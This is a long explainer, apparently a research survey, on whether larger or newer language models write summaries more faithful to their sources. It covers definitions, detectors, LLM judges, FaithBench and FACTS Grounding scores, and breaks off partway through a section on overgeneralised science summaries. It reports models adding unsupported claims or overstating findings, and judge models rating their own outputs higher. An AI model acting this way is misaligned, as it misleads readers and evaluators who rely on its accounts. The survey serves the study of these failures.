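# Does greater model capability make AI summaries more faithful to their sources?

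## What does it mean for a summary to be faithful?

Researchers call a summary faithful when the source document supports every claim in it. Summaries written by large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text to generate new text, sometimes contain claims that the source does not support. Researchers, students and reporters use these models to condense scientific papers, and some doctors use them to keep up with clinical research. Anyone who reads a summary in place of the document has to trust that its contents come from the document.

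Language models have become far better at difficult tasks since *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020) reported an early large-scale human study of unfaithful summaries. Many people would expect the summaries to have become more faithful too. Researchers can test this only if they define faithfulness separately from truth, thoroughness and general ability.

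### Support from the source

*FEQA*, by Durmus, He and Diab, describes a faithful summary as one that is factually consistent with its source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), turns that idea into a test. A sentence from the summary passes if an ordinary reader would agree with it once the words "according to the source" are put in front of it. The test allows rewording and modest inference. For example, if a source says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and that his first solo album was released in November 1968, a summary may add that he was 25 when the album came out. *Averaging Bias* (2026) is stricter. It instructs an automatic judge to fail a sentence unless every claim in it is directly supported by the source or follows trivially from it, and to reject doubtful cases.

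None of these tests checks whether the source is right. Whether a summary is true in the world is a separate property, factuality, which Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave to other methods. "Faithful" also describes a model's explanation of its own answer when the explanation names what really drove that answer. In that sense, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) found across 75 models that larger models' explanations were more faithful, although *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found no clear trend with size among proprietary models.

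### One source, five summaries

An invented report of a small clinical trial shows how the properties come apart:

> Researchers gave 40 adults with chronic insomnia either melatonin or a placebo for four weeks. On average, the melatonin group fell asleep 12 minutes sooner than the placebo group. Three people in the melatonin group reported headaches.

| Kind of summary | Text | Property it fails |
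|---|---|---|
| Faithful | In a four-week trial with 40 adults with insomnia, melatonin brought sleep 12 minutes sooner on average than a placebo, and three people who took it reported headaches. | None |
| Contradicting | In a four-week trial with 40 adults with insomnia, melatonin brought sleep 12 minutes later on average than a placebo, and three people who took it reported headaches. | Faithfulness (and factuality, if the report is accurate) |
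| Adding | In a four-week trial with 40 adults with insomnia, melatonin, a hormone that the pineal gland produces, brought sleep 12 minutes sooner on average than a placebo, and three people who took it reported headaches. | Faithfulness |
| Stretching | Melatonin helps patients with insomnia fall asleep sooner. | Faithfulness (it also leaves out most of the detail) |
| Omitting | In a four-week trial, 40 adults with insomnia took melatonin or a placebo, and three people who took melatonin reported headaches. | Completeness |

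The pineal gland does produce melatonin, so every word of the summary that adds this detail is true. It is still unfaithful, because the gland does not appear in the report. Conversely, if the real difference was 2 minutes and a typist entered 12 in the report, the faithful summary would repeat the error and still be faithful, because its purpose is to convey the report.

The summary that stretches the finding is harder to catch because it adds no outside facts. It leaves out that the trial covered 40 adults over four weeks and changes the result from past to present tense, which turns a finding about one group into a claim about patients in general. This trial cannot support that claim, though others might.

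Real summaries stretch findings in the same way. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) describes a study of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, which concluded that two specific weekly doses beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the dose, duration or comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee counted any broadening beyond the original text as an error, without asking whether the broader claim was medically sound, so they tested faithfulness rather than factuality. Their standard is strict enough that changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" counts as an error. But such small changes matter to a doctor deciding whether a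 result applies to a particular patient. Peters told Live Science, in *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, that generalisation can seem harmless or even helpful until the reader notices that the meaning has changed.

Completeness is the share of the source's key facts that a summary includes. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) defines a key fact as a short sentence that carries a single piece of important information and names at most two or three people, things or events. It calls faithfulness a "complementary but distinct dimension". For *UniSumEval* (2024), a collection of human judgements on summaries, annotators checked that each proposed key fact was significant, then looked for it in the summary.

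If each sentence of the melatonin report counts as one key fact, the omitting summary scores two out of three. It scores this well despite leaving out the only thing most readers wanted to know, because every key fact counts equally. Faithfulness doesn't account for omissions, so a model can improve its faithfulness simply by writing less. A summary that said only "The trial lasted four weeks" would be perfectly faithful but nearly useless.

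### Contradictions and additions

A claim in a summary is unsupported if it conflicts with the source or goes beyond it. Many studies call such claims hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material the source does not contain. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source do not count as hallucinations.

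The paper's running example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and was likely to face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". Both the name and the office appear in the article, but it does not describe Khan as a former mayor, so the error is intrinsic. Another summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the year is not in the article, so this detail is extrinsic.

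Later papers usually define the two types more simply. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) describes intrinsic hallucinations as content that contradicts the source and extrinsic ones as content that a reader cannot verify from it. Durmus and colleagues likewise asked annotators whether the information in an unfaithful sentence was absent from the source or contradicted it. These definitions are easier to apply, but they classify some errors differently. The stretching summary is intrinsic in the original sense because it uses only material from the melatonin report. Under the later wording it is extrinsic, because it contradicts nothing in the report. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the field's categories overlap in this way from paper to paper. A count of "intrinsic"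 errors in one study may therefore not match a count in another.

Extrinsic hallucinations, or additions, were much more common than intrinsic ones in the 2020 study. Trained annotators examined single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four automatic systems and by BBC journalists. Depending on the system, 17% to 20% of the automatic summaries contained an intrinsic hallucination and 63% to 72% contained an extrinsic one. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false as well as unsupported. These systems are tiny by present standards. The figures are also inflated because the journalists' summaries were really the articles' opening sentences, which often gave information that the rest of the article did not repeat. The annotators found extrinsic material in 73% of them, and the systems had learned to summarise from similar examples.

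Researchers disagree about whether a true addition should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge, as a good sports report does, if the result is factual, though they acknowledged that the field had no consensus. Their position leaves unclear how much outside knowledge a summary may use. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) quote an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary reported that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket would call the sentence fully supported, but others would not see the support because the passage doesn't mention the Masters.

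Ding and colleagues deal with this by giving such sentences a class of their own. Let D be the document, E the rest of what is known about the world, and s a sentence of the summary. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", and ¬s means that s is false. Their main classes are then:

- Supported: D ⊨ s.
- Contradicting: D ⊨ ¬s.
- Fabricated: D implies neither s nor ¬s, and E and D together do not imply s.
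- Out-Dependent: D alone does not imply s, but E and D together do.

The summary that adds information is Out-Dependent because it mentions the pineal gland. The summary that stretches the source's claim could be Out-Dependent or Fabricated, depending on what the wider research on melatonin shows, so an annotator would have to review that research before choosing a label.

Two graduate students sorted 2,044 summary sentences under this scheme, including some by GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. They labeled 74% as supported, about 15% as contradicting or fabricated, and another 9% as Out-Dependent. If faithfulness is defined without regard to truth in the world, that 9% also counts as unsupported, and the error rate rises from about 15% to about 24%. The choice of definition can therefore raise the error rate by more than half for the same summaries. The automatic detectors used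 in most large comparisons add further errors.

### Larger, newer, or trained to reason

Capability is how well a model performs on demanding tasks in general. The evidence on summaries makes sense only if we distinguish three meanings of "more capable." A model can be larger, with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It can belong to a newer generation, as when Peters and Chin-Yee compared four models widely used in January 2024 with six they tested in March 2025. Or it can be a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers, whereas a direct-answer model replies at once.

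These often change together, but not always. Siegel and colleagues found that accuracy on common-sense questions rose with size within a family of models, but that models of similar size from different families could differ widely. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) therefore sorts its 28 models into four groups by both size and reasoning, so that it doesn't compare large direct-answer models only with small reasoning models.

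Studies that do not separate the meanings can attribute a result to the wrong one. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) compared dialogue summaries by three models and found that a reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, did best on faithfulness and completeness. The paper attributes this to the model's better reasoning. But the other two models came from different developers with different training, one of them was considerably smaller, and the judge that scored the summaries was also a DeepSeek-R1 model. Reasoning may have helped, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from these other factors.

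### Why capability might help, and why it might not

The best argument for size is that larger models should understand documents better. Maynez and colleagues blamed intrinsic hallucinations on a failure to understand the document as a whole. Of the four systems they tested with human judges, the one pretrained on a large body of general text made the fewest intrinsic errors. It also produced the most faithful summaries, though the margin was small: 27% were faithful, compared with 25% for the next best system. But it produced the most summaries that were unfaithful but true as well, because the training that improved its understanding also gave it more knowledge to add.

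Better reading should reduce contradictions most, but they are now a smaller problem than fabrications. In the sentences that Ding and colleagues examined, fabrications made up about 12 of the 15 percentage points of unfaithful text. Some of these fabrications began as misreadings. For example, an article reported that five holes-in-one in a single day had equalled a record, and a summary credited the record to one golfer who had made two of them. A model that read better would avoid that mistake, but it could still understand the melatonin report and add a mention of the pineal gland.

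The hope for newer models is that instructions will make them faithful. Ding and colleagues instructed models to stick to the passage, using a prompt borrowed from a public ranking of summarisation models. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would be faithful by definition. But when Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of an overgeneral conclusion roughly doubled compared with a plain request for a summary. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have caused it, much as people told not to think of something think of it more, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that "inaccurate" doesn't cover every unfaithful addition. Melatonin does come from the pineal gland, so a summary that adds this fact is not inaccurate in the ordinary sense, even if the source doesn't mention it.

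The definition of capability does not require a model to stay within a document. Most hard tests reward a correct answer regardless of where the knowledge came from. In the notation of Ding and colleagues, a more capable model can work out more from E and D together, but faithfulness depends on D alone. Training a model to summarise does not necessarily teach it to stay within the document either. The systems of 2020 learned to predict the words of example summaries, and Maynez and colleagues pointed out that this does not necessarily reward faithfulness.

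Reasoning models have the further advantage that they can check a draft in their intermediate text, by listing its claims and looking for each one in the source. How much this helps depends on what the model checks the draft against. A line-by-line comparison with the melatonin report would remove the mention of the pineal gland, but a check against everything the model knows would leave it in because it is true.

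## How is faithfulness measured, and how reliably?

Researchers measure faithfulness by running small models that detect unsupported text, checking a summary one claim at a time, asking a large language model to judge the summary, or having people compare it with its source. Most large comparisons of models use automatic methods because human annotation is slow and expensive. But people still have to label some summaries, since researchers can only learn how often a detector is wrong by comparing its judgments with human ones.

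### Entailment detectors

An entailment detector takes two pieces of text and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a summary, researchers enter the source as the first text and the summary as the second, then use the probability that the source implies the summary as the score. The detector is trained mostly on pairs of single sentences.

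This worked badly at first. In one early test, such a model was right about 52% of summaries, barely better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the problem to length, because the detectors had learned from sentences and then had to cope with whole documents. In their example, a document of four sentences has a summary of three, and nothing in the document supports the last one. When the detector received both texts whole, it gave the summary a score of 0.91. Laban and colleagues instead scored every pair of sentences separately and kept the best match for each sentence of the summary:

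| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Best match | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The 0.04 exposes the unsupported sentence. The average of the three best matches, 0.67, is the score for the whole summary.

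A summary counts as faithful if that score meets a chosen threshold. This one would pass with a threshold of 0.5 and fail with a threshold of 0.7. A higher threshold catches more unfaithful summaries but also rejects more faithful ones. Two teams using different thresholds could therefore report different hallucination rates for the same detector and summaries. Averaging also hides isolated errors. If the summary had nine well-supported sentences instead of two, it would still score about 0.89 despite the unsupported one. A claim that combines facts from separate source sentences, such as George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out, may not match any one of those sentences.

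A detector's sensitivity is the share of unfaithful summaries it flags, and its specificity is the share of faithful summaries it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so guessing scores 50%. Laban and colleagues' best detector reached 74.4% across six collections of labelled summaries, about five percentage points above earlier methods.

Small detectors are still widely used. The AI company Vectara runs a public leaderboard of hallucination rates that covered more than 130 models by 2025. The leaderboard's detector, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million parameters, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). Such detectors do best on crude errors. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that recent methods find swapped names and flipped negations, but that changed quantities,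 reversed causes and reordered events remain hard to detect reliably.

### Checking claim by claim

To find out which parts of a summary are wrong, and how much of it, many researchers have a language model rewrite the summary as a list of short statements, then check each statement against the source. A single verdict on the whole summary doesn't show either. The share of statements that pass is the summary's claim precision. *TrueBrief* (2026), for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o both to write the statements and to check them.

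The melatonin summary that mentions the pineal gland might yield seven claims: the trial lasted four weeks, it had 40 adult participants, they had insomnia, melatonin is a hormone, the pineal gland produces it, people who took it fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on average than with a placebo, and three of them reported headaches. The report supports all but the hormone and pineal gland claims, so claim precision is five out of seven, or 71%. If the model keeps "a hormone that the pineal gland produces" as one claim, the score rises to five out of six, or 83%. The score therefore depends partly on how the model splits the text.

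Claim precision is the share of claims that the source supports, while hallucination rate is the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim. If a model writes ten summaries of ten claims each, and ten of the hundred claims are unsupported, its claim precision is 90%. Its hallucination rate is 10% if all the unsupported claims are in one summary and 100% if each summary contains one.

Splitting a summary into claims and checking each one separately makes some detectors more accurate and others less accurate. Tamber and colleagues tested seven specialised detectors on whole summaries and on separate claims, using four collections of human-labelled summaries. Checking claims separately raised average balanced accuracy for four detectors, in one case from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered it for the other three by up to 2.3 points. GPT-4o scored about 77% with whole summaries and 73% with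 separate claims, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

### Language models as judges

A large language model can judge a summary without special training if the prompt explains the task. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark in which models respond to requests about a document, including requests for summaries. One of its prompts tells the judge to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support, such as a greeting. The judge must quote the passage that supports each "supported" sentence and may use only trivial outside knowledge. A single unsupported sentence is enough to fail the response.

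The wording of the prompt greatly affects the results. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on 402 responses that people had already rated. With one prompt, GPT-4o passed 98% of the unfaithful responses. With another, which told it to double-check its work, GPT-4o passed only 18% of them but also failed 39% of the faithful ones. The researchers chose the prompt described above, with which GPT-4o passed 32% of the unfaithful responses and failed 17% of the faithful ones.

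Newer judges make many mistakes on this task too. For *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), an update to the benchmark, Google tested judges against 320 human-rated responses and chose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The published rates imply these counts:

| Judge | Unfaithful responses caught (of 68) | Faithful responses wrongly failed (of 252) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% |
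| Gemini 1.5 Pro (not chosen) | 10 | 3 | 81% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of any judge in the test, yet it missed 58 of the 68 unfaithful responses. Most responses were faithful, so a judge that labeled every one faithful would have been 79% accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can find unfaithful text. The Google team chose its judges with a measure that gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful responses.

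Judge models can also favour their own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. The benchmark averages the scores of several judges to reduce this bias, but averaging cannot remove errors they all share.

### Human annotation and FaithBench

Human annotation is the standard for testing the other methods. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li et al., 2025) is one of the most demanding collections of human labels. It contains short passages, mostly between about 100 and 400 words, and summaries of each by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every suspect span in the summaries and explained their reasons. When they selected text in a summary, a tool highlighted the sentences in the passage closest to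 it in meaning, because current models reword so freely that searching for matching phrases often fails.

The annotators labelled each marked stretch of text "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". Unwanted text contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither supported by it nor true. Benign text goes beyond the passage but agrees with common knowledge or sound reasoning, like the mention of the pineal gland. Questionable text is open to dispute. A summary takes the worst label given to any part of it, and a summary with no marked text is labelled "consistent".

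Even specialists disagreed about these labels. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement was 0.75 for the clear cases, which were labelled consistent or unwanted. It fell to 0.58 when questionable summaries were a separate class and benign ones counted as consistent. Bao and colleagues had the annotators work alone and then discuss their disagreements. Before those discussions, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

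Agreement between annotators varies just as much in other collections. Laban and colleagues calculated values from 0.53 to 0.80 for four older ones. *LongNovel* (2026), which covers summaries of Chinese novels, reports 0.82 to 1.00 depending on the type of error. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), whose 3,224 examples are answers to questions based on supplied documents, reports only 0.46 and attributes this to ambiguous examples. These figures come from different statistics, so small differences between them mean little. But where people disagree this much, some of a detector's apparent errors are cases where the label itself is disputed.

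The choice of label can also change which model looks best. When only unwanted text counts as hallucination, GPT-4o has the lowest rate on FaithBench, at 39%, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 44%. When benign and questionable text also count, GPT-3.5 Turbo has a lower rate than GPT-4o, 62% compared with 66%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fourth place to a tie for seventh, largely because benign additions were the worst fault in 21% of its summaries. Benign additions are unfaithful under the definition used in this report.

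These rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose difficult summaries. They ran five popular detectors over the summaries from Vectara's leaderboard and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Most detectors scored near 50% on the summaries of these passages. In the paper's first version, balanced accuracy ranged from 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 58% for GPT-4 Turbo.

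Detectors do better than this on ordinary summaries. The selection guaranteed low scores for some of the five detectors, because when they disagree about a summary, at least one must be wrong. But the selection cannot fully explain the result, because the three versions of a detector called MiniCheck played no part in it and still scored only 51% to 55%. In later tests by Tamber and colleagues, the best method reached 83% to 85% on each of three other collections but only 69% on FaithBench. The 69% is probably too high, because the tests left out the benign and questionable summaries.

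### Showing the judge human examples

FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues built on FaithBench, uses a language model to judge a summary with the help of annotations on other summaries of the same article. The model receives the article and the nine other summaries, along with the text that annotators marked in those nine, the labels they chose and the related parts of the article.

The examples raised balanced accuracy on the clear cases from 68.8% with the best ordinary prompt to 84.0% when OpenAI's o3-mini was the judge, and from 65.9% to 79.5% when GPT-4o was. When Tamber and colleagues put the benign and questionable summaries back in and counted them as unfaithful, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 65.2% to 77.6%.

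On the clear cases, FaithJudge with o3-mini flagged 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries (sensitivity 0.81) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones (specificity 0.87). Adding examples to the prompt raised sensitivity considerably and lowered specificity slightly. One likely reason is that different models make errors on the same parts of an article. Some passages in FaithBench deliberately combine information about two unrelated people in the same profession, and an example with that confusion marked would make it easier to spot in another summary.

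FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the annotators' ranking. Counting all three kinds of hallucination, it put six of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 16 for Vectara's existing leaderboard. But FaithJudge works only on articles that people have already annotated, so it cannot check a summary of a new document.

Even with human examples, the measured rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge prompts with three different judges on 511 responses by o3-mini, which included summaries as well as answers and descriptions based on supplied data. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 of them (6%), o3-mini itself flagged 64 (13%) and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 (18%). The three judges ranked the models they tested in nearly the same order, but a hallucination rate means little on its own, and comparing rates from studies with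 different judges is risky.

### How detector errors can reverse a ranking

If every model in a comparison faces the same detector, its errors might seem to cancel out. They do so only if the detector makes them equally often for each model. Let p be the true share of a model's summaries that are unfaithful. The detector flags some of these correctly, and it also flags some faithful summaries by mistake. The rate that a study reports is the sum of the two:

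observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Consider two imaginary models. Model B is more faithful than model A, but it rewords its sources more freely, and this triggers more false alarms. All the inputs here are illustrative:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of unfaithful summaries (p) | 5% | 3% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Unfaithful summaries flagged, as a share of all summaries | 4.00% | 2.40% |
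| Faithful summaries flagged, as a share of all summaries | 4.75% | 9.70% |
| Observed rate | 8.75% | 12.10% |

Model B is more faithful but looks considerably worse. About four-fifths of its flagged summaries are actually faithful. Testing more documents would only give more precise estimates of the same misleading flag rates.

The reversal comes entirely from the difference in specificity. If specificity were 0.95 for both models, model B would score 7.25% and the ranking would be correct, though the gap would shrink from 2 points to 1.5. When most summaries are faithful, each point of difference in specificity moves the observed gap by almost one point. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little unless researchers have validated the detector on each model's own style of summary.

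The example assumes fairly generous specificities. FaithJudge's specificity was 0.87 on its difficult articles, and GPT-5's was about 0.73 in Google's test. There is also some evidence that detectors' error rates depend on which model wrote the summary. Tamber and colleagues found that FaithJudge flagged too few summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, which were among the models in which annotators found the most unwanted hallucinations. That error narrows the measured gap between good and bad models, whereas the error in the example reverses it.

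False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 peer reviews from a machine learning conference with the papers under review and found errors of this kind in only 20 (1.7%). A detector with the sensitivity and specificity assumed for model A would catch 16 of those 20 and wrongly flag about 57 other reviews. As models become more faithful, a larger share of a detector's flags will be false alarms unless its specificity also improves.

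Reversals also happen with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge scored it 12.7 points lower and another 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma. The test used exam answers, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen with summaries, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict.

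Researchers can work backwards from the observed rate if they know the detector's error rates:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model B this gives (0.121 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 3%, which is correct. But if a team measured specificity only on model A's summaries and used 0.95 for both models, it would estimate model B's rate at 9.5% and widen the false gap. The same thing happened in Fiedler's test, where applying one set of error rates to both models left Gemma 33.0 points behind with the first judge and 21.8 with the second. A different method, which used human labels for each model's own answers, put Gemma ahead again but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

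Measuring a judge's error rates properly takes many human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how uncertainty about those rates affects the corrected score. In one of its examples, even with unlimited judged responses, it takes about 200 human-labelled ones to narrow the 95% confidence interval to ten percentage points, which is still much wider than the true difference of two points between models A and B.

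## Are larger and newer models more faithful?

Larger models are usually somewhat more faithful than smaller ones from the same family. The evidence on newer models conflicts. On Google's FACTS Grounding test, some models score far higher than their predecessors and others score lower. In summaries of medical research, most newer models overstated the findings more often than older ones did.

### Early evidence on pretraining and size

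Maynez and colleagues' study of BBC articles included a nearly controlled test of pretraining. The pretrained system did best, with 27% of its summaries faithful. A system with the same architecture and training articles, but which started from random parameters, produced faithful summaries 20.7% of the time.

Pretraining seems to have helped, but the evidence is weak. The pretrained system made fewer intrinsic and extrinsic errors than the same system without pretraining, but neither difference was statistically significant. A second pretrained system, built on an early GPT model, did so badly on automatic measures that the researchers left it out of the human assessment. They also achieved a gain almost as large as the one from pretraining without improving any model, by having an entailment detector choose among the four systems' summaries of each article. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5%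 were faithful.

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of size directly. It used a benchmark called FIB to test 23 models from six families, ranging from 1 billion to 176 billion parameters. For each news article, the researchers calculated whether the model gave a higher score to a faithful summary or an unfaithful one. The models did not write summaries themselves.

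The obvious rating is the probability that the model assigns to a summary after reading the article. But this favours short summaries, and also stock sentences that would be probable after any article. Tam and colleagues corrected for both:

score = [log P(summary | article) − log P(summary)] / T

P(summary) is the summary's probability without the article, and T is the summary's length in tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). The score measures how much more probable the article makes the summary, per token. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the faithful summary scores higher, so guessing gives 50%.

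The main set had 3,124 pairs from 500 BBC articles. Earlier summarisation systems wrote the unfaithful summaries. For the faithful ones, the researchers used the journalists' opening sentences, but had to edit about 90% of them to remove anything the article did not support.

Accuracy rose slightly with size in every model family except T0, whose 11-billion-parameter version did worse than its 3-billion-parameter version. Even BLOOM, the largest model in the test, scored the faithful summary higher only 72.4% of the time. For example, one article reported that a prize for good governance in Africa had gone unclaimed for the fourth time in five years, but BLOOM gave a higher score to a summary stating that the African Union had named a winner.

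Training data may have mattered more than size. T0 and another family, FLAN-T5, were both trained on the BBC summaries, and both did worse than models that weren't. Tam and colleagues suggest that the unsupported details in those summaries were the cause.

The result was very different for a smaller set of 457 pairs, in which the unfaithful summaries were sentences copied word for word from CNN and Daily Mail articles. (A copied sentence can mislead out of context, for instance if "he" now seems to refer to someone else.) BLOOM preferred the faithful summary in only 9.6% of these pairs. Models also preferred faithful copied summaries to reworded ones, so they were apparently responding to the copying itself. Choices in this kind of test can therefore reflect a preference for familiar wording rather than a judgement about whether the article supports the summary. The test also doesn't show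 what a model would write if asked for its own summary.

### Google's FACTS Grounding test

FACTS Grounding is closer to ordinary use because the models write their own responses. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each containing a document, a user request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, or roughly 24,000 English words, and come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. The requests are for summaries, answers to questions or rewritten versions of the text. The scores therefore measure faithfulness across these tasks, and a model could do better or worse on summaries alone.

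Google's judges also fail any response that does not properly address the request, so that models cannot pass by writing almost nothing. In an example from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report, and a model replies that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report supports every word, but the response fails because it is too vague to be useful.

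The December 2025 results allow several comparisons within model families. The score is the percentage of responses rated both faithful and useful, averaged over two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Comparison | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller and larger** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9 | 74.2 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 | 58.3 | 69.6 | +11.3 |
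| Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 | 43.1 | 54.7 | +11.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus | 61.8 | 62.1 | +0.3 |
| **Older and newer** | | | |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 45.6 | 69.6 | +24.0 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 69.6 | 50.0 | −19.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 69.0 | −5.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 56.1 | 61.8 | +5.7 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.8 | 62.1 | +7.3 |

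The developers do not publish the sizes of these models, so "larger" here means the one sold as the fuller version. The larger model was clearly more faithful in three of the four families. In the fourth, Claude 4.5, the gap between the two models was too small to distinguish from the margins of error, which range from 2 to 3.5 points.

Newer models did better in three comparisons and worse in two. The two declines look quite different when compared with results from the other tests in the same suite, which cover questions answered from memory, questions answered with a search engine, and questions about images. GPT-5.1 scored 12.6 points lower than GPT-5 on the memory questions and 15.3 points lower on the search questions. It performed worse in general under the test conditions, possibly because it did less thinking, so its low score is weak evidence on whether capability helps.

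Gemini 3 Pro is a clearer example of a model that became much better at finding and recalling facts without becoming more faithful. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13.2 points on the memory questions and 19.9 points on the search questions, but scored 5.2 points lower on faithfulness to a document.

Across all 15 models, scores on FACTS Grounding correlate only weakly with scores on the memory questions (about 0.33) and the search questions (about 0.18), where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Claude 4.5 Opus answered only 30.6% of the memory questions correctly, compared with 58.6% for Grok 4, but it scored higher than Grok 4 on FACTS Grounding.

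#### What the scores mean

The judges' mistakes compress the scale. In Google's check against human ratings, the two judges between them passed an average of 78% of the faithful responses and 42% of the unfaithful ones. If they made mistakes at the same rate for every model, and if f is the share of a model's responses that are faithful, then before any response fails for being unhelpful:

expected score = 78% × f + 42% × (1 − f)

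A perfectly faithful model would score only about 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% is close to the maximum. Each point of difference in the score would correspond to almost three points in f, so the 5-point gap between the two Gemini models would grow to about 14 points.

But the formula, which assumes the same judge error rates for every model, doesn't fit all the scores. It gives 42% to a model that is never faithful, yet OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. Either the judges were much harsher on these two models than on the responses in the check, or they failed many of the models' responses as unhelpful. The main results give only the combined score, so they don't show which explanation is right.

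The judges may also favour themselves and related models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 came second and third in the test they judged, behind another Gemini 2.5 model. A bias as small as the 3% Jacovi and colleagues measured could not explain the 24-point gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but it could account for some of the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro if the judge also favours other models of its own generation.

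A later result makes the trend look even less regular. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards, ranked GPT-5.2 first on FACTS Grounding on 25 March 2026, with 76.17%. If the scoring had not changed, three successive OpenAI releases scored about 70%, 50% and 76%. The best score on the test had risen only two points since December. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on the memory and search questions at that time, but not on documents.

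### Overgeneralised summaries of science

Peters and Chin-Yee provide the most direct evidence that newer models can be less faithful. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models: 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The abstracts came from 200 papers, half in medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half in general science journals such as *Nature*. The 100 full articles reported clinical studies.

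The researchers looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a result:

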